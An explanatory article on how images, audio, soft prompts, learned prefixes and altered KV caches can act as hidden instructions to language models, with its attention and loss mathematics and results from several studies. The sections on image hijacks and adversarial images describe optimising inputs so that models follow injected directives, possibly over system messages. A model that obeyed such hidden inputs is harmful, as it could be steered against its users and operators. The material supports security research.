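# Images, sounds and learned vectors that act as instructions to language models

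## How a model receives input, and what it means for an image or vector to equal a prompt

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is to follow. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People steer them with prompts, which are written instructions placed before or beside a request. For example, a model that receives the prompt "Respond in Spanish" with a question about the weather will usually answer in Spanish.

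Software converts the words of a prompt into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and the network computes only with those. Many current models also accept images and sound, which reach the network as vectors too. A directive, meaning anything in a model's input or stored state that specifies how the model should behave, therefore need not be a sentence that a person can read. Researchers have produced vectors, images and recordings that make a model act roughly as if someone had typed an instruction. Judging how close the match is, and who could use it, requires some knowledge of how input travels through a model.

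### From a sentence to a sequence of vectors

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Gemma 4, a family of models with downloadable weights, has 262,000 entries, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). "Respond in Spanish" becomes a few tokens. Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up the token's embedding, a vector learned in training.

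Text input requires the lookup, but a model can also process vectors that belong to no token in its vocabulary, as noted in *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, a documentation page for vLLM, a program that many organisations use to run models. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, state that every written prompt has an equivalent sequence of vectors, but a sequence of vectors need not have an equivalent written prompt. Soft prompts, which are short runs of learned vectors placed among the embeddings, can therefore use vectors that no written prompt would produce.

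The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention lets positions in the sequence draw on one another. For every position the model computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It compares the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ and converts the scores into weights that sum to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_r \exp(q_i \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})}$$

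Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The output at position $i$ is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. This is how "Spanish" can affect the first word of an answer thousands of tokens later. The later position gives weight to the earlier one and takes in its value. Nothing in the formula refers to words, so a vector from any source has a key and a value and can receive attention in the same way.

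Models write one token at a time and store the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache, so they don't have to recompute them at each step. Raschka's *kv cache* gives the example of the prompt "Time flies". The model computes and stores keys and values for both words at every layer. If the next word is "fast", it computes keys and values only for that word and compares the new query with the stored keys. Google DeepMind puts the cache for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 at 1.1 gigabytes for about 32,000 tokens of text. Once the cache exists, the model no longer needs the original text, so anyone who can load a different cache can change what the model attends to without changing the visible prompt.

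### How an image reaches the same place

Most current vision-language models, according to *LRCP* (2026), consist of an image encoder, a projector and a language model. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, set out the steps. The encoder, itself a neural network, converts the picture into a series of vectors, each tied to a small patch of it. The projector maps each of these to a vector of the same length as a text embedding. The model then joins the two series into one,

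$$[\,p_1, \ldots, p_m,\; e_1, \ldots, e_n\,],$$

where the $p$'s come from the image and the $e$'s from the text, and the language model's layers process the whole. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same arrangement in Qwen 2.5 VL, a Chinese open-weight model, where the patch vectors enter the context like the embedding of any other token.

A language model needs little preparation to take images as input. Krojer and colleagues trained only the projector, a three-layer network, and left the weights of the encoder and the language model unchanged. An AI judge gave the combined models' captions an average score of 6.0 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for Qwen2-VL, a fully trained commercial-grade model.

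A picture also takes up far more of the sequence than a short instruction does. Gemma 4 cuts images into patches 16 pixels wide and, as Hugging Face documents, pools every nine patches into one. At the default setting, an image of about 645,000 pixels becomes 280 vectors, and the maximum is 1,120. The 12-billion-parameter version has no encoder. It turns patches of raw pixels into vectors with a single matrix multiplication, plus information about position. It handles sound similarly, with one vector for every 40 milliseconds of recording. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* describes the audio as projected into the same dimensional space as text tokens.

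Image vectors can share a space with word embeddings without resembling them. Krojer and colleagues looked up the vocabulary entries nearest to each image vector and found that these made sense as a description for only 32% of the vectors, averaged over 15 models and all the layers they studied. The figure rose to 68% when they instead compared the image vectors with the language model's internal vectors for words in the context of whole sentences. Some models also receive image features outside the joined sequence, by a route that typed text does not have. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a design that also adds image features at later layers of the language model, and *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines nine models that do this in three different ways.

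### Adjusting the input while the model stays fixed

Training normally changes a model's weights through gradient descent. This procedure calculates, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the model's error, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. The same method can adjust the input instead. The experimenter freezes the weights, calculates how the error would change if a number in a soft prompt or the brightness of a pixel went up slightly, and changes that value to reduce the error. "Error" can mean any measurable gap between what the model does and what the experimenter wants, such as the probability it gives to English words when the goal is Spanish.

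Gradients are hard to use on text because tokens are discrete, and a token such as "Spanish" cannot be changed by a small amount. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) calls this the central obstacle to optimising written prompts, and its experiments had to use methods that swap whole tokens. Vectors, pixels and sound waves, by contrast, vary smoothly or nearly so. Computing the gradients requires access to the model's weights, known as white-box access.

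To optimise an input until it acts like a prompt, one needs a measure of how far apart two behaviours are. A model's output is a probability distribution, and the usual measure is the KL divergence,

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

which is zero only when $P$ and $Q$ are identical. Suppose that after "Respond in Spanish" a model opens its answer with a Spanish word 90% of the time and an English word 10% of the time. An input that produces an 80–20 split lies at a divergence of about 0.04, and one that produces an even split at about 0.37. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ in the second case gives 0.51, so the order matters.

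*Prompt Baking* (2024) breaks the divergence for a whole response into a sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the text that the prompted model would have written up to that point. Small differences therefore add up over a long answer. Melamed and colleagues (2023) collected 100 responses to the prompt "Name two ways to aerate soil" and asked GPT-4 to guess the prompt from those responses. The guess, a question about aerating soil in a garden, had a divergence of 19.4 from the original, while a partly garbled string found by optimisation had a divergence of 3.7. The garbled string was much closer, but 3.7 is not close in absolute terms. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits how much the probability of any outcome can differ between two distributions, but it gives no limit once the divergence passes 2.

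### Behavioural equivalence

An input $x$ is behaviourally equivalent to a written prompt $p$, on a given model, if for every request $r$

$$D_{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid p, r)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid x, r)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. An image would be equivalent to "respond in Spanish" if the model, given the image and any question, answered with nearly the same probabilities as it would given the sentence and that question. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Image Hijacks*, set almost this condition as the target for prompt matching, the optimisation of an image to imitate a chosen prompt. They pair the written prompt with an ordinary picture, so that the model receives an image on both sides of the comparison.

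No experiment can test "every request", so researchers use requests that they kept out of the optimisation, and the choice of these matters. Bailey and colleagues observe that a prompt saying the Eiffel Tower is in Rome makes no real difference to the answer to a question about the capital of the United States. On a test set of such questions, an image with no effect would appear to match the prompt very well. "Respond in Spanish" is easier to test because it changes the answer to nearly every request.

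An image can also make a model follow an instruction without being equivalent to the typed prompt. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) optimised images to make three vision-language models answer in Spanish, and compared them with a typed instruction to do so. On MiniGPT-4 the typed instruction produced Spanish 79% of the time and the images 80%. On LLaVA the figures were 1% and 21%, and on InstructBLIP 1% and 37%. The images were not equivalent to the typed instruction on those two models, because they produced Spanish much more often. This gap arose because Zhang and colleagues optimised the images towards Spanish answers written by ChatGPT, rather than towards the target model's own response to the typed instruction. The similar rates on MiniGPT-4 do not establish equivalence either, since two inputs can produce Spanish equally often and still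 lead to different answers.

### Same output, same representation, same authority

Equivalence as just defined concerns only outputs. The model may still represent the two inputs differently, and the evidence suggests that it often does. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) optimised garbled text prompts to imitate readable ones, then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. The classifiers distinguished the two kinds of prompt with high accuracy, even when they used only a few of the activations, although the outputs were similar. In informal tests, Bailey and colleagues tried to move an image's embeddings towards those of a written prompt, but could not get them close enough to affect behaviour much. Optimising the image to match the prompt's outputs worked.

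Image and text inputs can lead to similar internal representations of a task. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) gave models simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, through instructions, text examples or image examples. The embeddings of images and text stayed distinct, but activations at a position near the end of the sequence grouped by task, regardless of how the task was presented. When the researchers copied the activation vector at that position from a run with text examples into a run with only an image, the model Idefics2 answered correctly 51% of the time, compared with 18% when it received the text examples in its prompt. The study used six tasks with very short answers, and a standing instruction about language or conduct may not compress into a single vector as well.

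Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which a company's system message outranks a user's message. Petrov and colleagues note that a transformer, the design behind nearly all these models, has no built-in separation between the system prompt, the user's text and the model's own reply. Special tokens mark the boundaries, and training teaches the model to respect them. Suppose a system message requires English and a user types "respond in Spanish". A well-trained model should stay in English. An image that has the same effect as the typed sentence on ordinary questions might also fail to override the system message, or it might succeed because the training covered only typed attempts. The image could meet the definition of equivalence in either case, unless the test requests include such conflicts.

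### Who can supply which input

Anyone can supply text, images and sound, even people who never use the model, because an assistant may read a web page or open an attachment on a user's behalf. Whoever hosts the model normally controls the embeddings and KV caches, and whoever trains it controls the weights. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an outside attacker cannot use soft prompts for injection, because the attacker has no way to insert vectors into someone else's conversation. They try to get a similar effect with images, which outsiders can supply.

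A host can loosen this arrangement. vLLM accepts embeddings from clients if the operator switches the feature on, and allows them anywhere in a conversation, including the system message. Its documentation advises enabling this only for trusted users, because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the program. NIST's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a related bug in some versions, since fixed, that let malicious embeddings crash the server and possibly run code on it. Both problems involve faulty data, so a well-formed vector that carries an unwanted directive would trigger neither. Hosts may also have ordinary reasons to work with embeddings. For example, NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* describes an intermediary that converts users' text into vectors before passing it to the server that runs the model.

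Open weights make these roles overlap further. Google counts more than 150 million downloads of Gemma 4 models. Anyone who runs a copy is its host, and anyone who fine-tunes that copy is also its trainer. They also have the white-box access needed to optimise an image against the model, and could then send that image to other people who run it. If a model's weights are secret, an outsider can still submit any image but cannot compute gradients, and has to hope that an image optimised against another model also works on this one.

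Results on soft prompts, learned prefixes and altered caches therefore matter mainly to operators, who could install an instruction that appears in no written prompt, and to auditors, who would have to find it. They do not show that an outside attacker could do the same with a photograph, because pixels have a limited range and must pass through the encoder and projector, which may be unable to produce the necessary vectors. The experiments relevant to outside attackers start from actual images and sounds, and the most informative of these use a model whose weights the attacker did not have.

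## How soft prompts and prefix tuning are trained and how well they work

Soft prompts and learned prefixes began as a way to save storage. Until 2021, developers who wanted a language model to do one task well, such as summarising news, usually fine-tuned it. Fine-tuning changes all the model's weights, so each task needs its own copy of the model. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, froze the model and learned a small set of vectors for each task instead. A few months later, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, applied a simpler version to T5, a family of Google models. Each copy of the largest T5 takes up 42 gigabytes, while a five-vector soft prompt for it contains 20,480 numbers.

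### Training a soft prompt

Training requires examples of the task, each with an input $x$ and a desired output $y$, such as an article and its summary.

1. Create $n$ vectors $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, each as long as a token embedding. Fill them with random numbers or with copies of the embeddings of real words.
2. Look up the embeddings of the input and put the new vectors in front, giving $[\,p_1, \ldots, p_n,\; e_1, \ldots, e_m\,]$.
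3. Run the frozen model on this sequence and compute the loss from the probability it gives to each token of the desired output.
4. Update the new vectors by one step of gradient descent. Leave everything else as it was and go on to the next examples.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(P) = -\sum_{t=1}^{k} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid P, x, y_{<t}),$$

where $P$ stands for the learned vectors, $\theta$ for the frozen weights and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the output that precedes token $t$. A desired token to which the model gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11.

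Lester and colleagues ran this cycle 30,000 times, using 32 examples each time and usually 100 vectors. Their learning rate, which sets how far the numbers move at each step, was 0.3, compared with 0.001 when they fine-tuned the same models. The trainable numbers sit at the start of the computation, so the gradient has to pass back through every frozen layer to reach them. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) says this makes a soft prompt a weaker way to adjust the model than LoRA, a popular method that trains small matrices added to the weights inside the layers.

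### Training a prefix

A soft prompt sets only the input to the first layer, and the frozen weights determine what happens at those positions in every later layer. Prefix tuning sets the keys and values at all layers directly. Li and Liang write the internal state at position $i$ as

$$h_i = \begin{cases} P_\theta[i,:] & \text{if } i \text{ belongs to the prefix,} \\ \mathrm{LM}_\phi(z_i, h_{<i}) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

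Here $h_i$ contains the keys and values of every layer at position $i$, $z_i$ is the token at that position, $\phi$ stands for the frozen weights, and $\theta$ now denotes the trainable numbers. The model computes $h_i$ from the token and everything before it, except at prefix positions, where it copies $h_i$ from a table of learned numbers. A prefix is therefore a set of entries in the KV cache that later tokens attend to, although no text produced them. The loss and the training cycle are the same as for a soft prompt.

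In early trials, Li and Liang found that updating this table directly was unstable and very sensitive to the learning rate and the starting values. Instead, they trained a smaller table together with a feedforward network that converted each of its rows into a row of the full table. After training, they kept only the resulting prefix.

### Counting the learned numbers

A soft prompt of $n$ vectors contains $n \times d$ numbers, where $d$ is the length of an embedding. A prefix of the same length contains $2 \times n \times L \times d_k$ numbers, because each of the $L$ layers has a key and a value of length $d_k$ at every position.

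Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers, embeddings of 4,096 numbers, and keys and values of 1,024 numbers each. A 32-vector soft prompt for this model has 131,072 numbers, about 0.002% of the model's eight billion weights. A 32-vector prefix has 2,097,152, or about 0.03%. Training can involve many more numbers. *PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) lists 34,177,536 trainable numbers for a 32-vector prefix on this model, nearly all of them in the temporary network.

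### Written prompts, soft prompts and prefixes by expressive power

A soft prompt can match any written prompt exactly, because a trainer can set each $p_i$ to the embedding of the prompt's $i$-th token. But most soft prompts have no exact written counterpart of the same length. The vocabulary is finite, so ten-token prompts can produce only a finite set of output distributions, while the output probabilities vary continuously with ten soft vectors. Some written prompt may come close, but this is not guaranteed.

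A soft prompt at the start of the input can be converted into a prefix with identical effect. In chat models, each position attends only to itself and earlier ones, so the soft prompt's keys and values do not depend on the text that follows. Anyone with access to the model can compute them once, save them and use them as a prefix. Most prefixes cannot be converted into soft prompts of the same length, because a prefix has more numbers to choose freely. In Llama 3 8B, each position has 65,536 numbers in a prefix's keys and values, but only 4,096 in a soft prompt. Li and Liang accordingly rank written prompts as the least expressive, soft prompts above them and prefixes highest.

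This ranking is not exact for T5. Its encoder, the part that processes the input, lets every position attend to every other, so the model's internal vectors for a soft prompt change with each input, which a fixed prefix could not reproduce. Lester and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage of their method.

Even if a prefix is expressive enough that good settings of its numbers exist, gradient descent may not find them. Prefix tuning also leaves the model's weights unchanged, and theorists have used this to derive limits on what even the best prefix can do.

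### The experiments of 2021

Li and Liang tested prefixes on two writing tasks. They used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to turn small tables into sentences, in versions with 345 million and 774 million weights. For example, "name: Starbucks | type: coffee shop" becomes "Starbucks serves coffee." They used BART, a model from Facebook, to summarise BBC news articles.

Prefixes with about 0.1% as many parameters as the model matched or beat full fine-tuning at turning tables into text. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written sentences on a scale up to 100. With the smaller GPT-2, prefixes scored 69.7 on restaurant descriptions and fine-tuning scored 68.2. On a dataset of tables from many domains, the scores were 46.4 and 46.2. Prefixes led by much more on a third dataset, 55.1 to 46.5, but the lead came entirely from subjects absent from the training examples, and fine-tuning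 was slightly ahead on familiar ones.

Prefixes did less well at summarising articles. Fine-tuning scored 37.25 on ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap, while prefixes scored 36.05 with 2% as many numbers as the model and 35.05 with 0.1%. Li and Liang suggest this may be because the articles were on average 17 times as long as the tables, and because summarising may demand more comprehension. When examples were scarce, between 50 and 500, prefixes beat fine-tuning on tables by an average of 2.9 BLEU points.

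Test scores rose as prefixes grew to about 200 vectors for summaries and 10 for tables, then fell slightly. Training loss kept falling beyond those lengths, so the longest prefixes were probably overfitting.

When Li and Liang trained vectors only at the input layer, as a soft prompt, the score on restaurant descriptions dropped from 69.7 to 62.2 with ten vectors. Using twenty vectors did not help, and a single vector scored 48.1. They concluded that the input layer alone was not expressive enough. Moving the vectors from before the table to between the table and the answer lowered the score by only two or three points, although vectors placed there cannot affect how the model processes the table.

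Starting values mattered most when data were scarce. Random numbers gave poor and erratic results. Li and Liang got better results by running real words through the model and using the resulting keys and values as the starting point. Words related to the task, such as "summarization", worked slightly better than unrelated words such as "elephant" or "divide", but even the unrelated words worked better than random numbers.

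Lester and colleagues' results suggest that soft prompts had performed poorly partly because the models were small. They trained soft prompts on T5 models with 77 million to 11 billion weights and tested them on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks such as answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. Soft prompts did worse than fine-tuning on small models, but the gap narrowed as model size increased and closed at 11 billion weights. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) summarises the results as showing that soft prompts become comparable with full fine-tuning only at around ten billion weights.

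The largest model was also the least sensitive to the details of training. It did well even with a single vector, whereas most of the smaller ones needed more. Starting the vectors from real words or from the names of the permitted answers helped the smaller models but made no difference at 11 billion weights. The largest T5 has about 32 times as many weights as the smaller GPT-2, which may explain why input-layer vectors were enough for T5 but not for GPT-2. The tasks also differed, since most SuperGLUE tasks require choosing a label, while Li and Liang's models had to write whole sentences.

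How well soft prompts worked also depended on the model's original training. T5 was trained to fill gaps in text marked with special tokens, and its outputs always began with such a token. A soft prompt often failed to override this pattern, and several mid-sized models scored zero on many tasks because they never produced a permitted answer. Lester and colleagues fixed this by training T5 for another 100,000 steps on continuing ordinary text before tuning the prompts.

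Leaving the weights unchanged helped when the test material differed from the training material. After training on questions about Wikipedia articles, the largest model scored 66.8 on questions about textbooks with a soft prompt and 54.3 with full fine-tuning. The gap was much smaller on five other datasets, and fine-tuning scored higher on two of them.

### Results on more recent models

Soft prompts and prefix tuning did much worse in later comparisons. Belanec and colleagues trained several methods on the chat version of Llama 3 8B with 27 datasets. LoRA averaged 80.1 points, soft prompts 50.0 and prefixes 45.9. On 21 of the 27 datasets, the model did worse with a trained soft prompt than with no training.

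The training settings may be part of the explanation. Belanec and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for every method, 6,000 times smaller than the rate Lester and colleagues used, though the two groups used different optimisers. Belanec and colleagues' soft prompts started as 100 random vocabulary entries. If training barely changed them, the model was receiving something like 100 random words before each question. They write that better results would probably require tuning the settings for each dataset. This explanation is weaker for prefixes, because Li and Liang's default learning rate was also 0.00005.

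Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, also found prefixes much less accurate than LoRA. On a task of sorting encyclopedia abstracts into 14 classes, a 32-vector prefix reached 61.3% accuracy with Llama 2 7B, compared with 90.1% for LoRA. With Qwen2.5 3B, a smaller model, the prefix reached 82.0% and LoRA 89.5%. These tests used one training example per class, so they are weak evidence of what a prefix can do with plenty of data.

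Wang and colleagues blame the way attention divides its weight, since any share that goes to the prefix comes out of the share for the user's input. They write the output of attention as

$$o_i' = (1-\alpha_i)\,o_i + \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j,$$

where $o_i$ is the output without the prefix, the $v_j$ are the prefix's values, and $\alpha_i$ is the total weight on the prefix. If all positions scored equally, a 32-vector prefix would take 24% of the weight beside a 100-token input and 0.3% beside a 10,000-token one. A long prefix can crowd out the input, and a long input can drown the prefix. Written prompts compete for attention in the same way, however, and chat models often follow short ones over long conversations. The trade-off can therefore explain only part of the gap, unless learned prefixes are worse than text at attracting attention when it matters.

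Soft prompts performed much better in a study from November 2026. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, trained 32 vectors to make frozen models rate chatbot replies as human annotators had. The annotators had scored replies from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation, and 9,615 of these ratings served as training examples. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

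Qwen 3.5 9B scored −0.40 on toxicity, worse than chance, with a short written rubric, and 0.76 with the longer guideline that the annotators had followed. Adding trained vectors to the short rubric worked better than either written version on every scale and for all four models tested, counting the better of two starting points in each case. With the added vectors, Qwen 3.5 9B also agreed with the annotators more closely than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did with the short rubric alone.

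Janusko and colleagues then removed the rubric in both training and testing, so that only the vectors specified the task. Agreement on Qwen 3.5 9B rose slightly, by 0.03 to 0.08. On Llama 3.1 8B it fell on all three scales, including from 0.75 to 0.58 for toxicity. The rise on Qwen may be an artefact, because in this condition the researchers took the most probable of the five digits instead of letting the model write its answer. Even so, 32 vectors could fully replace the short rubric on Qwen, but only partly on Llama, which is of similar size.

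They also tested random, untrained vectors to see whether any vectors would have this effect. These improved some of the worst baselines, perhaps by disturbing a model that was giving nearly every reply the same score, but trained vectors did better in nearly every case. The advice to start training from real words held for the Llama models, but random starting values worked slightly better on Qwen 3.5 9B.

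| Study | Model | What was trained | Learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Liang | GPT-2, 345 million weights | Prefix | 0.00005 (default) | Level with or above full fine-tuning on tables |
| Lester and colleagues | T5, 11 billion | Soft prompt | 0.3 | Level with full fine-tuning |
| Belanec and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Soft prompt and prefix | 0.00005 | 30 and 34 points below LoRA |
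| Wang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Prefix | 0.00002 | 29 to 46 points below LoRA |
| Janusko and colleagues | Qwen 3.5 9B | Soft prompt | 0.03 | Above a detailed written guideline |

The two successful soft prompt studies used much higher learning rates than the unsuccessful one. This suggests that soft prompts still work on recent models if the settings are chosen carefully, though no study in the table varied the learning rate alone. The case for plain prefixes on these models is weaker.

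Few developers use either method. Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (2026) examined 20,834 descriptions of published models that each named exactly one lightweight training method, and 98.4% named LoRA.

### Learning a task and copying an instruction

All these experiments trained one set of vectors per task, using examples of good answers. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) rates soft prompts as working at this coarse level but too imprecise to control finer points of behaviour. The loss doesn't refer to a written instruction, so the vectors can encode anything the desired answers have in common. A soft prompt trained on Spanish answers might make the model answer in Spanish, but also imitate the length and tone of those answers.

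In some cases there was no prompted behaviour to copy. Li and Liang report that GPT-2 and BART failed when given a plain instruction such as "summarize the following table in one sentence", but did their tasks well with prefixes. Lester and colleagues also found that T5 did poorly with the written prompts that worked on GPT-3. The vectors trained by Janusko and colleagues led to ratings that matched the annotators' better than those from the written guideline. Vectors that exactly reproduced the guideline's effect would have scored the same as the guideline, so these had learned how the annotators actually rated, including habits that the guideline may not mention.

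Two soft prompts with equal scores can also give different answers. Lester and colleagues trained five soft prompts for each SuperGLUE task on the same frozen model and combined their answers by vote. On a task about word meanings, the five averaged 76.2% and the vote reached 77.4%, so they must have answered some questions differently. To make a soft prompt copy a particular instruction, a trainer has to train it on the probabilities that the same model gives when it receives that instruction, instead of on example answers.

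## What a learned prefix can and cannot make a fixed model do

A prefix for a mid-sized model contains millions of adjustable numbers, and theorists have proved that in some transformers a single vector is enough to produce any output. Other proofs show that a prefix cannot change basic parts of a model's computation, however long it is trained. These results are compatible because they concern different models. Most proofs of arbitrary control rely on a network that theorists designed for the purpose, whereas a developer training a prefix has to use the model as it is.

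### How much one vector can select

If a model always picks its most likely next token, a one-token prompt from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens can select at most $V$ different continuations. A vector can take more than $V$ values, and Petrov and colleagues designed a transformer that makes use of this. It can produce any sequence of $N$ tokens when prompted with a single suitably chosen vector.

The vector lists the tokens to write. Suppose the vocabulary has ten tokens, numbered 1 to 10, and the desired output is 4, 9, 1. The vector is (0.3, 0.8, 0), where each entry is the token's number minus one, divided by ten. One attention head always puts its full weight on this vector, and another extracts the current position. A small feedforward network then picks out the entry for that position and converts it back into a token.

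A second theorem covers replies that depend on what the user types. If the vocabulary has three tokens and each question and answer is one token long, there are $3^3 = 27$ ways to assign an answer to every question. One-token written prompts can select at most three of them. In another specially designed network, a single vector can select any of the 27 because the vector contains the answer to each question. The same construction works for a vocabulary of any size, provided the vector has one entry per token.

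Petrov and colleagues also counted continuations in LLaMA-7B, a real model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Prompting it with each token in turn produced 24,426 different continuations, because some tokens led to the same text. By varying a single vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token continuations without searching exhaustively. A vector can therefore make a real model produce more different continuations than a token can. But there are about $10^{45}$ possible ten-token sequences, so the count is no evidence that the right vector could make LLaMA-7B write any given one.

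### The effect of a prefix on one attention layer

In an ordinary model the matrices that compute queries, keys and values come from pretraining, and a prefix does not change them. Write $w_{ij}$ for the numerator of the attention formula, $\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})$, which is the unnormalised weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. A one-vector prefix with key $k_0$ and value $v_0$ adds a term $w_{i0}$ to the denominator and leaves the numerators alone, so the original weight $a_{ij}$ on each token of the text becomes

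$$a'_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{w_{i0} + \sum_r w_{ir}} = (1-\alpha_i)\,a_{ij}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{w_{i0}}{w_{i0} + \sum_r w_{ir}}.$$

Every weight shrinks by the same factor, so the layer's output is $o'_i = \alpha_i\, v_0 + (1-\alpha_i)\, o_i$, which is Wang and colleagues' formula with a single prefix vector.

In a text of two tokens with unnormalised weights 3 and 1, the tokens get 75% and 25% of the attention. If their values are, for simplicity, the single numbers 10 and 2, the output is 8. A prefix with unnormalised weight 4 and value −4 takes half the attention and leaves 37.5% and 12.5% for the two tokens. The output falls to 2, which is half of −4 plus half of 8, but the first token still gets three times the weight of the second, and no prefix can change that ratio. In Petrov and colleagues' example, if "tomato" attends most to "salad" in some sentence, it will still attend more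 to "salad" than to any other word of the sentence after someone adds a prefix. Full fine-tuning can change this because it changes the matrices that produce the queries and keys.

A prefix of $n$ vectors adds a weighted mixture of $n$ values, so it can push the output in up to $n$ independent directions, depending on the input. Trained prefixes seem to use little of this freedom. Petrov and colleagues found that attention was split among the prefix positions in nearly the same way whatever the input was. In their formulation, each learned vector determines both a key, which has to attract attention, and a value, which has to push the output in a useful direction. They suspect the cause is a conflict between these two requirements. Li and Liang's version of prefix tuning learns keys and values separately, so this explanation would not apply to it.

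### Skills the model has and skills it lacks

A model's training data may include a sentence such as "I didn't enjoy the movie" followed by more of the review, by a label marking it as negative, or by a French translation. The sentence alone does not determine which of these should come next. Petrov and colleagues proposed that a prefix can select one by shifting the output of attention towards a task the model can already do, but cannot add a new task. They tested the idea on small transformers that processed lists of ten digits between 0 and 7.

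In one experiment, a model with one layer and one attention head was trained only to sort lists into ascending order, and it sorted 91% of them without error. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort into descending order with 85% accuracy, while a one-vector prefix achieved 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest numbers first. Descending order requires attending to the largest first, and the formula rules out that kind of change. The prefix did affect the model, since accuracy on ascending order also fell to 0%.

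Another model, with one layer and four heads, was trained on four tasks in equal proportion: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to every number and adding two. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the model did each about a quarter of the time. Training a prefix for any one task raised accuracy on it to between 90% and 98%. Without a prefix, the attention output at the end of the list did not indicate which task the model would do. With a prefix, the outputs fell into separate clusters, one per task. Petrov and colleagues think the attention heads prepare all four solutions at once, and the shift caused by the prefix determines which one the later part of the network produces.

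They then trained a deeper model on the same four tasks and tried ten-vector prefixes on two new tasks. The model reached 93% accuracy at sorting a list in ascending order and adding one to every number, which combines two skills it had already learned. It reached only 1% at replacing each number with the count of its occurrences in the list. Two transformer layers with two heads are enough to do this counting exactly, but the model's training tasks had not required it.

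The line between combined and new skills is clear in these experiments because the researchers chose everything the models learned. Nobody has a full list of what a large language model has learned. A model trained on much of the internet has many skills to combine, so relatively few requests may require a new one. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly studied toy problems, and leave open how far the limits apply to large models.

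### A prompt as evidence about the task

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a similar boundary by way of probability. Suppose a network learns to predict sequences from many sources and never receives a label saying which source it is dealing with. The best it can do is to infer the source from the sequence so far:

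$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}) = \int P(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}, \tau)\; P(\tau \mid x_{1:n})\, d\tau.$$

Here $\tau$ is the source, and $P(\tau \mid x_{1:n})$ is its probability given the sequence. A sufficiently capable network comes close to this ideal just by learning to predict well. On this account, a prompt is evidence about $\tau$, and a good prompt concentrates the probability on the right source.

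Genewein and colleagues trained small networks on sequences of coin flips, with each coin's chance of heads drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the ideal prediction for another head is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. They then tried to adapt the networks to a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time, for which the best prediction is always 20%. An ordinary prompt for this task is a run of invented flips. After six of them, an ideal predictor would start at 12.5% if none were heads and at 25% if one was. In both cases, the real flips that follow would keep changing the estimate.

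The researchers tried all 64 prompts of six coin flips, and none made the network's predictions optimal. A prefix of six learned vectors did, both in a transformer and in an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sequence one step at a time. They trained the vectors on sequences of 50 flips, and predictions were still close to optimal after 200. Each vector was a full embedding of 128 numbers. Optimising a prefix restricted to the two-number format in which coin flips enter the network was not enough to make predictions optimal.

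For this target, the main advantage of soft vectors is that they are short. A prompt of a thousand invented coin flips with 200 heads would also keep an ideal predictor's estimate very close to 20%. Genewein and colleagues show that there is always an ordinary prompt long enough to work if the target is one of the sources the predictor was trained on.

An ordinary prompt that makes the predictor behave correctly may not exist if the target is a mixture of sources. The researchers next used a coin that was equally likely to be one of two types, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. After six heads in ten flips, the 80% coin is 16 times as likely as the other, and the best prediction for another head is 76%. A predictor that starts with all biases equally likely gives 58%. To predict correctly, it would have to concentrate its probability on two separate values, but any run of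 flips leaves it with a single-peaked distribution, so no ordinary prompt can make it do this.

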